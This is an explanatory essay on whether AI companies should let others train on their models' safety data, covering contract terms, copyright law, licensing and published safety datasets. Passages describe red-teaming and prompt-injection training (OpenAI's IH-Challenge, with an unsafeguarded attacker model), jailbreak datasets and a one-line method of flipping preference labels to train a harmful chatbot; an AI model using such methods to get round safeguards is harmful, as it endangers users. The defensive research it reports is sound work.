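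The main worry is that ordinary customers with real accounts would abuse an exemption. A start-up could request 200,000 advice dialogues, say they were for safety, and use them mainly to make its chatbot better at conversation. The claim would be hard to disprove, and the start-up might half believe it. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts because impostors were using them. An exemption based on the customer's stated purpose would therefore be weak. One based on the content of the data would be harder to cheat, since a customer couldn't pass off a working computer program as a refusal, but it would need to exclude cases such as DeepSeek's politically safe replies.

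### Asking first

Defenders can also argue that honest developers don't need an exemption because they can ask the company that made the model for permission. The company then learns who is asking and what they plan to build. It can allow training on refusals but not on reasoning traces, or require the developer to publish safety tests. A standing exemption allows none of this unless the company writes such conditions into it beforehand.

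But permission on request is a good answer only if companies grant it reasonably often, and figures on requests and approvals are hard to find for any of them. Anthropic mentions written permission on its help page without explaining how to apply, how long a decision takes or what would count in an applicant's favour. OpenAI's terms for individuals and Google's terms for Gemini developers don't describe a permission procedure, although Google's threat report condemns only distillation "without permission", which implies that somebody could get it.

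Frontier companies also have a conflict of interest when they decide whether to grant permission. In the invented example of ten chatbot companies, the frontier company refused to write an exemption because it would lose more in sales than it gained from safer rivals. It would refuse a rival's request for permission for the same reason. A start-up that applies must also describe its unreleased product to a competitor. University researchers would probably fare better because they take few sales from anyone, but they are also the least able to wait three months for a reply. Defenders of the restriction could strengthen their case considerably by persuading the companies to publish criteria, answer by a deadline and report how many requests they approve.

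### Who would pay for the data?

The argument that safety is a public good can also be used against an exemption. An exemption would help more developers use good alignment data today, but it might leave frontier companies with less reason to improve the models that generate it.

Whether an exemption discourages this work depends on how much profit a company loses to rivals and how much it earns from generating their data. Suppose a frontier company is deciding whether to spend $20 million on teaching its model to handle difficult requests well. With the ban in place, it expects $24 million in extra profit from customers who want a safer product, so it goes ahead. Under an exemption, nine rivals copy much of the improvement and the extra profit falls to $15 million. The company would then lose $5 million on the project, and would drop it unless it made enough from the rivals, who have to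 pay it to generate their data. If it clears $0.6 million on each of them, it earns back $5.4 million, which makes the project just worth doing.

The real figures could fall on either side. Under an exemption, rivals could copy only what they could get by prompting the model, and companies would not have to hand over their internal datasets. Companies also have reasons to invest in safety even if rivals copy the results, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping their own agents from damaging a customer's servers. Their complaints about free riding are about capabilities, and none of their accounts of the 2026 campaigns describes a safety project cut because a rival copied the results. The argument is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it.

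ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers some indirect evidence about who loses from free riding. Its founder banned researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. Several smaller Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken it, though other factors may also explain this. If distillation did help them, ByteDance lost ground by holding back, and a defender of the restriction would conclude that the companies imposing it should enforce it better. A supporter of an exemption would reply that a developer with ByteDance's scruples should at least be able to copy the safety training.

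### One teacher, many students

If many developers train on one company's safety data, their models may share its mistakes. For instance, if Claude were too ready to trust anyone who claims to be a doctor, dozens of chatbots trained on its advice dialogues could have the same weakness, and the same trick would work on all of them. Users would also lose the chance to catch the error by asking a second model.

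How much shared faults matter depends on the kind of harm. Suppose ten developers each make their own safety data, with an independent 10% chance of a particular serious fault. On average, one of the ten models will have the fault, and the chance that all ten have it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten instead train on a frontier model's data, which has only a 3% chance of the fault, and every model inherits it, the average number of faulty models falls to 0.3, but the chance that all ten are faulty rises to 3%. The shared data is clearly better if the fault harms one user at a time, but separate data might be safer if an attacker could exploit the fault in every model at once.

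But developers who respect the ban turn to a handful of open-weight models, so keeping it wouldn't give them ten independent teachers. The Japanese and Swiss teams, for example, both used Qwen models. Exempting the data of several frontier companies would add teachers to that list. Without an exemption, DeepSeek is one of the easiest teachers to use legally. If Anthropic is right about DeepSeek's censorship-safe replies, a developer who relies on DeepSeek's models for advice dialogues could end up with a chatbot that changes the subject when asked about a dissident.

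## The case against any restriction, and how far the law backs one

Some critics want the companies to drop the ban on training with their models' outputs altogether. They don't want an exemption for alignment data, because asking for one accepts that the companies may forbid everything else. Dropping the ban would also remove the need to decide what counts as alignment data. The critics' main complaint is that the ban is unfair, and judges may care about that too.

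### Training on everyone else's work

Frontier companies trained their models on billions of web pages that other people wrote, mostly without asking. When authors sued, the companies answered that such training is fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Yet their contracts forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. Letting the companies do both would create an "uncomfortable asymmetry", according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), an article on whether such terms have any legal force. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford.

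Anthropic has won in court with the fair use argument. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use. The authors had worried about a flood of competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that schoolchildren were being taught to write. A start-up that trains on Claude's stories could say much the same to Anthropic. (Alsup did not excuse the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.)

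So the companies get little sympathy when they complain of theft. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls this schadenfreude "not misplaced", but also points out that many defenders of open models have something to gain. Academics, including Artzi, depend on these models for research.

The companies can reply that their customers made a promise, while the people who trained on web pages did not. But many websites have terms of use too. Henderson and Lemley cite a press report that OpenAI might have broken YouTube's terms when it trained its video tool, Sora.

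A better reply is that the companies should apply one rule to everybody, but it could be either free copying or copying only with permission and payment. Suppose a novelist wants AI companies to pay for training on her books. She gains nothing when a start-up distils Claude, because a second company then profits from her work without paying her.

The charge of inconsistency is also weaker for alignment data than for most other outputs. Claude knows about French cooking because people wrote about it, but the way it declines a request to read a partner's messages owes much more to Anthropic, which wrote Claude's constitution and paid for the training. If the companies should give back what they took from the public, the public has a better claim to Claude's recipes than to its refusals. The case for sharing the refusals therefore has to rest on safety.

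### A licence in return

The dispute widened in June 2026 over Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. Under those limits, a researcher could comply with every term of the contract and still get worse help.

Mark Saroufim, an engineer known for his work on the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch, responded by proposing a "Researcher Reciprocity License". A reciprocal licence lets people use a work if they offer something similar in return. Under some open-source software licences, for example, anyone may change the code, but whoever distributes a changed version must share it on the same terms. Applied to AI research, the principle would let a frontier company use outsiders' code only if outsiders could use its models for their own research.

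Researchers would start from a stronger legal position than the companies. People write research code, so copyright usually covers it, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a US appeals court held that an author can enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through copyright. However, a company with a good fair use defence could ignore those conditions, because it needs no licence to train on a paper or a code repository. The conditions would matter mainly when the company copied a researcher's software into its own systems. Restricting who may use the code would also have drawbacks for the researcher. The licence would not count as open source under the usual definition, which forbids discrimination between users, and many firms avoid code with unusual terms.

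### American start-ups and Chinese teachers

In September 2026 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called for an American distillation regime. Such rules could let American developers distil American models, or require frontier companies to license their outputs at a set price. Either would go well beyond an exemption for alignment data.

The strongest reason to want such rules is that developers can already train on the outputs of other models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western labs use Chinese models as teacher models and as sources of synthetic training data, citing the American developer Thinking Machines as an example. It also cites a finding that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. If Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba are right, an American start-up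 that trains on Qwen may be learning from Claude indirectly, after Alibaba has taken the legal risk.

The output-use restriction probably explains only part of Qwen's popularity, because anyone can download the models and run them cheaply. Y Combinator and Sequoia also invest in start-ups that would benefit from distilling Claude or GPT. Still, a ban puts American start-ups at a disadvantage when they obey it and Chinese developers evade it.

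The industry's public statements support Tan less than they might seem to. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies, including Y Combinator and later OpenAI, signed the July letter defending open-weight models. The letter NVIDIA published advocates targeted legal and commercial frameworks over sweeping restrictions on techniques. A contract term that bans using outputs to train competing models could count as a commercial framework, so OpenAI could sign the letter and keep its own ban.

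If the companies dropped the ban, they would probably protect themselves in other ways. They could charge more for bulk use or show customers less of what their models write, as OpenAI already does with reasoning traces. A researcher who wanted only refusals might then pay more for them than under a narrow exemption.

### Who owns a refusal?

Suppose a start-up with an Anthropic account has Claude write 20,000 refusal demonstrations and trains a rival chatbot on them. Henderson and Lemley think Anthropic almost certainly has no copyright in Claude's answers. Copyright would be its strongest legal protection, because it binds even people who never agreed to a contract.

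US copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office compared a prompt to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words of each line, so the poem has no human author and no copyright. A federal court applied the same rule to machine-made art that year in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025.

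Anthropic's staff had even less to do with the wording of a refusal than the start-up did. They built the model but didn't know anyone would ask for this refusal. Anthropic's contract, which hands over the company's rights in outputs "if any", may therefore hand over nothing. The start-up might own a thin copyright in its own contribution if its employees rewrote many of the demonstrations, or chose and arranged them with some creativity.

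When Anthropic released its constitution under CC0, it gave up the argument that stories based on the constitution borrow from a text that people wrote. So for most alignment data, the company has to rely on the start-up's promise.

### A promise without copyright

A company can easily prove that a user promised to follow its terms. Most American courts enforce a website's terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them, and Anthropic makes people accept its terms before they open an account. Henderson and Lemley think courts enforce such terms too readily, but accept that the companies can easily meet the standard.

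The harder problem is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law governs contracts in the United States, and the federal Copyright Act overrides any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright, such as a right to stop people from copying a text. This rule, called express preemption, can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress deliberately left some material free to copy and states shouldn't be able to undo that choice.

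Courts ask whether the state-law claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as one. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a licence against a buyer who had broken it by using a database of telephone listings commercially. It reasoned that a contract binds only the two sides while copyright binds everyone, so the two are not equivalent. On that view, Anthropic would have a good case against the start-up.

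The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of use. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley see distillation as almost exactly the same situation, because a company uses a contract to control what others make from text it doesn't own.

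*Genius* is an imperfect match because Google only displayed the lyrics, while a start-up that trains on refusals produces a model that may never repeat them. Anthropic could also argue that its clause is about access to its service rather than copying. That argument is weaker for OpenAI's clause, which restricts the use of output. The *Genius* ruling was also an unpublished order, which doesn't bind later panels of the same court.

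Henderson and Lemley also describe conflict preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it would obstruct the purposes of federal law. Alsup applied it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), where X invoked its terms of use to sue a company that had collected public posts from X and sold the data. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. Alsup dismissed the claims because X wanted to exclude others from material that it had no right to keep to itself, its terms left no room for fair use, and it would have taken material out of the public domain.

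Henderson and Lemley think that a ban on training competitors has all three faults. If other courts follow Alsup, the restriction would be hard to enforce. But his ruling doesn't bind other judges, and he distinguished mass-market terms from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length. A large customer that negotiated its contract with Anthropic might therefore be bound by the restriction, while a start-up under the standard terms could escape it.

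Where the companies sue also matters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California, in the Ninth Circuit. Henderson and Lemley say only that the Ninth Circuit "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach, so a lawyer could not tell the start-up with much confidence whether it would win.

### Misuse and antitrust

Even if Anthropic established a copyright in Claude's refusals, the start-up could raise the defence of copyright misuse, which stops an owner from using a copyright to control things it doesn't cover. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. Anthropic's clause has no 99-year term, but it also uses access to one product to prevent the development of another.

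Antitrust law is a less certain defence. A company may generally choose its customers, and a court rejected antitrust claims against LinkedIn for cutting off hiQ, a firm that collected data from public profiles. Judges are more suspicious when a company will deal only with people who promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), for example, a court let a case proceed over claims that LinkedIn gave firms better access to its data if they signed non-compete agreements.

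The start-up would usually also have to show that Anthropic has market power, which would be hard while Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google and anyone can download DeepSeek's models. If the start-up succeeded, Anthropic would need a good reason for its clause. Safety might be a good reason to ban training rivals on Claude's help with cyber attacks, but it is a poor reason to ban training them to refuse such help. An exemption for alignment data could therefore make the rest of the restriction easier to defend.

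Henderson and Lemley similarly think courts are more likely to enforce rules against harmful uses, such as writing malware, than rules against competition, because the former protect the public rather than the company's sales. But the restrictions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google place on the use of outputs are all rules against competition.

### People who never signed

A contract is even weaker against a developer who downloads the refusals from a public repository. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on an object, such as a copy of a program, against its next owner. A model's answer comes with no such restriction, and the company usually says it doesn't own the answer.

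The company could sue the customer who published the file. It would have to show that publishing the file broke the terms and prove how much money it lost, which is difficult for a company that doesn't claim to own the text. A judgment against the customer, such as a university lab, also wouldn't apply to someone else who had trained a chatbot on the file.

Other laws don't back a restriction in an ordinary case. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, but Anthropic sends its answers openly to the customer who asked for them. OpenAI does lock away its models' hidden reasoning, but reasoning written by a model probably isn't copyrighted, so bypassing the lock may not break the Act. Henderson and Lemley think trespass and anti-hacking claims are unlikely to help either.

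The large campaigns of 2026 were different because the operators lied to get access. A company that sues over thousands of false accounts can base its case on the deception, without claiming to own the answers. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ is encouraging for the companies here, because in 2022 a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake profiles. A complaint about deception would not apply to a university that collects refusals openly.

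### Why the clause rarely gets tested

Writing in 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, though developers had had plenty of opportunities. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on answers from OpenAI's system and openly described how they did it. Another group published UltraFeedback, a large set of preference data that GPT-4 had labelled. Meta sent takedown notices when its first Llama model leaked, but gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

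The companies have a reason not to sue. If OpenAI sued a start-up for breaking its terms and won, websites could cite the ruling to enforce their own terms against OpenAI, while a loss would help make such terms unenforceable everywhere. Henderson and Lemley suspect that similar reasons explain why Google has not challenged the scraping of YouTube. The 2026 campaigns gave the companies far more sympathetic cases, but the companies describe responding by closing accounts, adding filters and appealing to government. Published rulings about restrictions on using outputs are still hard to find.

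### Europe

The restriction may be stronger in the European Union. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a flight-comparison website had taken prices from Ryanair's site after accepting terms that forbade it. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protected the prices, the EU's Database Directive would not limit what Ryanair could forbid by contract, though national law still might. This is nearly the reverse of Alsup's reasoning, in which the lack of copyright counted against the contract.

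The special database right itself would probably not help Anthropic, because it protects investment in collecting existing material, not in creating new material, and Claude creates its refusals. So a European developer who downloads a file without agreeing to any terms is probably as free to train on it as an American one. But a European customer with an account has less reason than an American customer to expect a court to set aside the promise not to train on outputs.

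### If Congress acts

The restriction's main weakness is preemption, which lets federal law override state contract law. Congress could remove that weakness by passing a statute on distillation, within the limits of the Constitution. A state legislature could not do so as easily, because its statute might itself conflict with the Copyright Act.

OpenAI asked Congress for such legislation in November 2026. The White House memo and the security agencies' advisory on distillation are only warnings and don't give companies a right to sue. Another idea in Washington is to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations it names. That would penalise particular companies without affecting a Swiss university.

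Henderson and Lemley would also prefer statutes to private terms, but they want legislators to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. A law against fraud and covert extraction would do that fairly well, but a law against all "unauthorised" distillation would let each company decide, through its terms of use, which customers were breaking the law. Unless Congress added an exception for research or safety work, a university that trained a small chat model on Claude's refusals could be treated like the operator of thousands of false accounts.

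Under present American law, an exemption would mainly remove doubt. It would still be useful, because people obey terms that a court might not enforce. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, threatened to "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. It removed the threat after researchers testing for infringement said it had a chilling effect. The Japanese team also rejected every dataset made with GPT, Claude or Llama without waiting for a court ruling. Anthropic can also close an account without going to court, so an exemption would need to include a promise not to close researchers' accounts over permitted data.

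Under a broad statute, customers who trained on refusals without permission would risk breaking federal law as well as a contract of doubtful enforceability. An exemption would give them that permission. The statute could also apply to developers who never agreed to a contract. A start-up that finds 20,000 of Claude's refusals in a public repository can mostly ignore Anthropic's terms today, but under the statute it would need to know where the file came from and whether an exemption covered it.

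## The middle course: releasing chosen datasets under a licence

Advocates of a middle course want the companies to publish selected safety datasets, or license them to named users, while keeping the general ban on training with outputs. If Anthropic had published the 20,000 refusals itself, for example, their source would be clear.

In practice, a licensed release differs from an exemption in who prompts the model. Anthropic has Claude write the refusals, whereas under an exemption a start-up does so and keeps whatever Claude returns. Anthropic's staff might generate 60,000 refusals, discard 10,000 that lecture the user or explain too much about the poison, and publish the rest in March as version 1.0. Anthropic then knows exactly what it has released. If somebody finds a fault in the file in June, developers can tell from the version number whether they trained their chatbots on the faulty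 version.

The start-up loses some freedom in return. If it sells a pharmacy app in Tamil, it needs examples about medicines in Tamil, and a general English dataset won't contain many. Under an exemption, it could have a frontier model write them. A released dataset also goes out of date, because people keep finding new ways to make chatbots misbehave.

Releasing a dataset also costs the frontier company more. In the invented example of ten chatbot companies, each of the nine rivals spent $1 million having the frontier model write a corpus. If the frontier company wrote and published one corpus instead, the industry would save $8 million, but the frontier company would pay the $1 million for that corpus and still lose sales to stronger rivals. It could limit those losses by releasing only data that wouldn't help rivals win customers. If the choice is left to the company, it will probably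 release less than outsiders need.

### Anthropic's preference data

Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a large preference dataset, in 2022, before Claude was on sale. Crowdworkers talked to a model and picked the better of two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness (the "HH" in the name). *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the model's size as 52 billion parameters. About 42,000 of the comparisons, roughly a quarter of the dataset, were for harmlessness. Anthropic chose the MIT licence, so anyone may use the data, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Since Anthropic also made the model, no other company's terms apply.

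On the dataset's card, the page that describes it, Anthropic advises developers to train a separate scoring model on the comparisons. It warns them not to fine-tune a chatbot directly on the conversations, because the chatbot would probably become harmful.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) show why in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for a safety reason or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because they failed to be useful. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had picked them because the alternative was worse. If the sample is typical, no careful developer would want a chatbot to copy about 37,000 of the 42,000 preferred answers.

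In fairness to Anthropic, a scoring model can learn something from a choice between two bad answers. But the MIT licence doesn't require anyone to follow the card's advice. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves followed a published training recipe and so fine-tuned small models on the preferred answers before using the comparisons. They report that developers have trained more than 200 models on the dataset.

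Anthropic published a companion set of transcripts in which crowdworkers tried to make a model misbehave. In the datasheet, which appears in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic asks people to use the transcripts only for research and for building classifiers of harmful text, and warns that they could also be used to train a more harmful model. It hosts the files but doesn't maintain them, and it ruled out later corrections. A company that can inspect and revise a dataset won't necessarily do either, so advocates of licensed release should ask companies to promise both.

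### OpenAI's tasks with a built-in marker

OpenAI released a very different dataset in March 2026. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow the more trusted of two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's order of trust, from highest to lowest, is the system message, which sets the overall rules, then the developer, the user, and text returned by tools such as a search engine. A chatbot that respects this order won't reveal a secret PIN when a user begs for it, or forward someone's emails when a web page tells it to.

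Each task contains a trusted instruction, a gap for a conflicting message and a short computer program that checks the reply. A model wrote the tasks and programs, along with a few replies that should pass and a few that should fail. The team kept only the tasks whose programs correctly separated the two groups, then reviewed them by hand. During training, a second model with its safeguards removed fills the gap. It tries a message on the model being trained, checks whether that model follows it, and revises the message to make it harder to resist. Reinforcement learning rewards the replies that pass.

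Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message included a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Paid attackers who could keep refining their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. The model did as well as before on science and mathematics questions, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score also fell slightly.

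The design suits a company worried about distillation, because a student model that trains on these tasks never imitates GPT's answers. It writes its own replies, and a program marks them. However, this only works for tasks that a program can mark. The team left out tasks such as jailbreaks, where success is a matter of judgment. A short program also couldn't check whether advice about a father's will was wise.

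The dataset also includes harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. When the team trained without them, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A maker that has already tested a mixture can share all of it.

OpenAI published the tasks and the marking programs but not the attacking model, so other developers have to supply their own. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) offers the dataset for further research but doesn't mention a licence. This is a poor example for other companies to follow, because a cautious lawyer will want to know whether "research" includes developing a product.

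By September 2025 OpenAI had also published collective-alignment-1, about 20,500 rows recording how members of the public ranked model answers to questions about values. Comparable training sets from Google and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Anthropic gave away its constitution, but training stories and dialogues based on such a document would be more useful to a small developer.

### Safety data from everyone else

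Outside the frontier companies, one of the cleanest examples is a safety dataset from Gretel (2024), a synthetic-data company. Each of its 8,361 records has a prompt, a response and a safer response. Gretel generated them with three open-weight models from IBM, Alibaba and Mistral, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, and released the dataset under the same licence. A start-up can train a commercial chatbot on the records without worrying about anyone else's terms. However, the three models were small even for 2024, so they are no substitute for a frontier model.

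Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has released much larger sets. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 prompts and responses, and WildGuardMix has about 92,000 labelled examples. *HARC* (2026), a paper on making refusals harder to bypass, lists both under ODC-BY, a database licence that permits any use with credit. But ODC-BY covers the collection, not the rights in each text. Ai2 also made both sets with help from OpenAI's models, so the Japanese team that rejects any dataset made with GPT would have to reject these too.

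Ai2 is open about this kind of inheritance. Its Tulu 3 collection for fine-tuning chatbots is also under ODC-BY, but *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) notes that separate licences apply to some of its parts. Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 takes many of its prompts from HH-RLHF and adds answers by a small Mistral model. It is released under CC BY 4.0, which requires credit.

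| Dataset | Size | Model that wrote the text | Licence | Inherited terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | About 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, a quarter of the whole | Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters | MIT | None |
| IH-Challenge (OpenAI, 2026) | 19 basic task types, with many variations | A language model used by OpenAI | None in the announcement | None known |
| Safety alignment set (Gretel, 2024) | 8,361 records | Granite 3.0 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Nemo | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 for all three models |
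| WildJailbreak (Ai2, 2024) | About 262,000 pairs | Mainly OpenAI models | ODC-BY | OpenAI's restriction on its customers |
| WildGuardMix (Ai2, 2024) | About 92,000 examples | GPT-4 and others | ODC-BY | OpenAI's restriction on its customers |
| Aegis 2.0 (Nvidia, 2025) | Over 33,000 exchanges | Mistral 7B | CC BY 4.0 | MIT notice for the HH-RLHF prompts |

Licence labels can be misleading. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both Alpaca and UltraChat, two popular sets of training conversations. *HARC* lists Alpaca under a licence that forbids commercial use and UltraChat under MIT. OpenAI's restriction on using its outputs was the same for both, so the labels reflect how cautious each dataset's researchers were. A developer who reads only the label would conclude that UltraChat is safe to build a product on.

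Restrictions also spread when people combine datasets. *Legend* (2024) describes a safety set that combines part of HH-RLHF, which allows commercial use, with a Peking University set that does not, so the combined set is non-commercial. Some data sources display no licence. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) names three, including a collection of conversations for training safety filters. Its researchers treated the accompanying papers as permission for academic use, but a company's lawyers might not accept that interpretation.

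A frontier company could avoid most of these problems. It owns the model that generates the data, so it can release the dataset under a single licence, with no terms inherited from another company's model. Ai2 can't do that with text generated by GPT-4, which OpenAI owns.

### Licensing the teacher

A company can also release a whole model and let people train on its outputs. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using outputs to improve any other large language model. The licence for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, allowed this on conditions. One condition is that developers who distribute a model trained on the outputs must give it a name beginning with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out also need a separate licence from Meta.

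Those conditions have put people off, and the Japanese team still avoids Llama's outputs. A university that had spent two years on its own model would have to put another company's brand at the start of the model's name because it trained on some of Llama's refusals. DeepSeek lets developers distil R1 under the MIT licence with no naming rule, which may be one reason they find Chinese teacher models convenient.

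In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, together called gpt-oss, under Apache 2.0, a licence that doesn't restrict outputs. So a developer may have gpt-oss write 20,000 refusals and train a rival chatbot on them, but may not do the same with OpenAI's best models. The Swiss team relied on this when it had a safety version of gpt-oss write its new answers.

For the start-up with the Tamil pharmacy app, a model licensed as a teacher is more useful than a fixed dataset because it can generate the examples the start-up needs. The company that releases the model gives up more than it would by releasing a dataset, since the model can generate programming answers as well as refusals. But the company can choose how capable the released model is. OpenAI can permit distillation from gpt-oss without exposing the reasoning of its strongest models, and this may be the easiest form of the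 middle course for a company to accept. The safety value of this approach depends on how much worse the weaker model's examples are.

### Access for testing

Anthropic has made an exception for safety before, though it did not cover training. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, they had also connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

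Anthropic said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which it called standard practice in the industry. It didn't clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

The exception depends on the customer's purpose. A rival that qualifies may ask Claude 5,000 questions about self-harm and score the answers, but may not fine-tune its own model on them. Many of the saved answers would make good refusal demonstrations, so Anthropic has to trust the rival not to train on them. Evidently it is willing to do that for testing, which makes it harder to argue that any access by a competitor is too dangerous.

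The case also shows that access can be insecure when a competitor controls it. In June 2025 Anthropic had withdrawn most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company. A published dataset is more dependable because Anthropic can't take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Choosing the terms

| Licence design | What it allows | How it fails |
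|---|---|---|
| Public-domain dedication, such as CC0 | Any use, without conditions | The maker can't object to misuse or insist on credit |
| Attribution, such as CC BY, ODC-BY or MIT | Any use, if the user gives credit or keeps a notice | The credit gets lost when people merge files |
| Research only, or non-commercial, such as CC BY-NC | Studies and unpaid projects | Companies can't use the data in the chatbots that most people talk to |
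| Safety use only | Training a model to behave safely, or building a filter | The maker can't see what a user trains, and the same data can teach the opposite |
| Share-alike, such as GPL-3.0 | Any use, if adapted versions carry the same terms | Nobody is sure whether a trained model counts as an adapted version |
| Pool open to members | Exchange of data among companies that sign | Small developers get nothing, and the members risk an antitrust claim |

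Research-only terms are popular with universities, and they would help a group that wants to test whether training on refusals improves a small model. But they do little for the public if the benefit is meant to come from safer products. If the group finds that a set of refusals halves the rate of dangerous answers, a start-up still can't use those refusals to train the chatbot it sells.

A safety-only licence is hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the rules of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions on how people may use their models. It concluded that such rules are difficult to enforce and that developers rarely explain how they try. Rules on the use of data are even harder to enforce, because the maker of a dataset has no log of prompts to check. Someone who wants a harmful chatbot can also swap the labels in a preference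 dataset, so that training favours the worse answer of each pair.

Share-alike terms could stop a company from taking a public dataset of safety examples, improving it and keeping the result private. SafeChain, a set of safety reasoning traces, is licensed under GPL-3.0, according to *SAFEPATH* (2025). The GPL is a software licence that requires people who distribute a changed program to share its source code. It is unclear whether a company that trained a chatbot on GPL-licensed data would have to publish the chatbot's parameters, so many companies would use other data.

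Licence conditions on Claude's refusals also have a legal weakness, because the text probably has no copyright. Creative Commons licences impose no conditions on uses that the law already permits without a licence, so a non-commercial label on a file containing only Claude's text might bind nobody in the United States. Conditions on HH-RLHF would have a stronger legal basis because people wrote half of each conversation.

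Anthropic could require everyone to accept a contract before downloading. The contract would bind the people who accepted it, but not those who got a copy that one of them had posted elsewhere. The output-use restriction has the same gap. Conditions are therefore most useful when the company releasing the data knows who is receiving it. For example, a company could license 5,000 safety reasoning traces to a named university for a year, forbid it to pass them on and require it to report the results. A negotiated contract like this would also be easier to enforce than standard terms.

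A public-domain dedication or an attribution licence therefore looks best for refusals. Stricter terms would mostly deter careful developers, who are likely to use the data well. Companies should reserve contracts with named users for data that transfers more of the model's skill.

### A pool agreed between rivals

Frontier companies could also pool their safety data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, already runs a voluntary arrangement for its members to share information about risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members at the time as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead found very few public details about how the arrangement works. A pool for training data would need an agreement between competitors, which would have to comply with antitrust law.

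Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, a test called the rule of reason. He thinks that even collaborations that would pass this test may never happen, because companies fear the cost of litigation.

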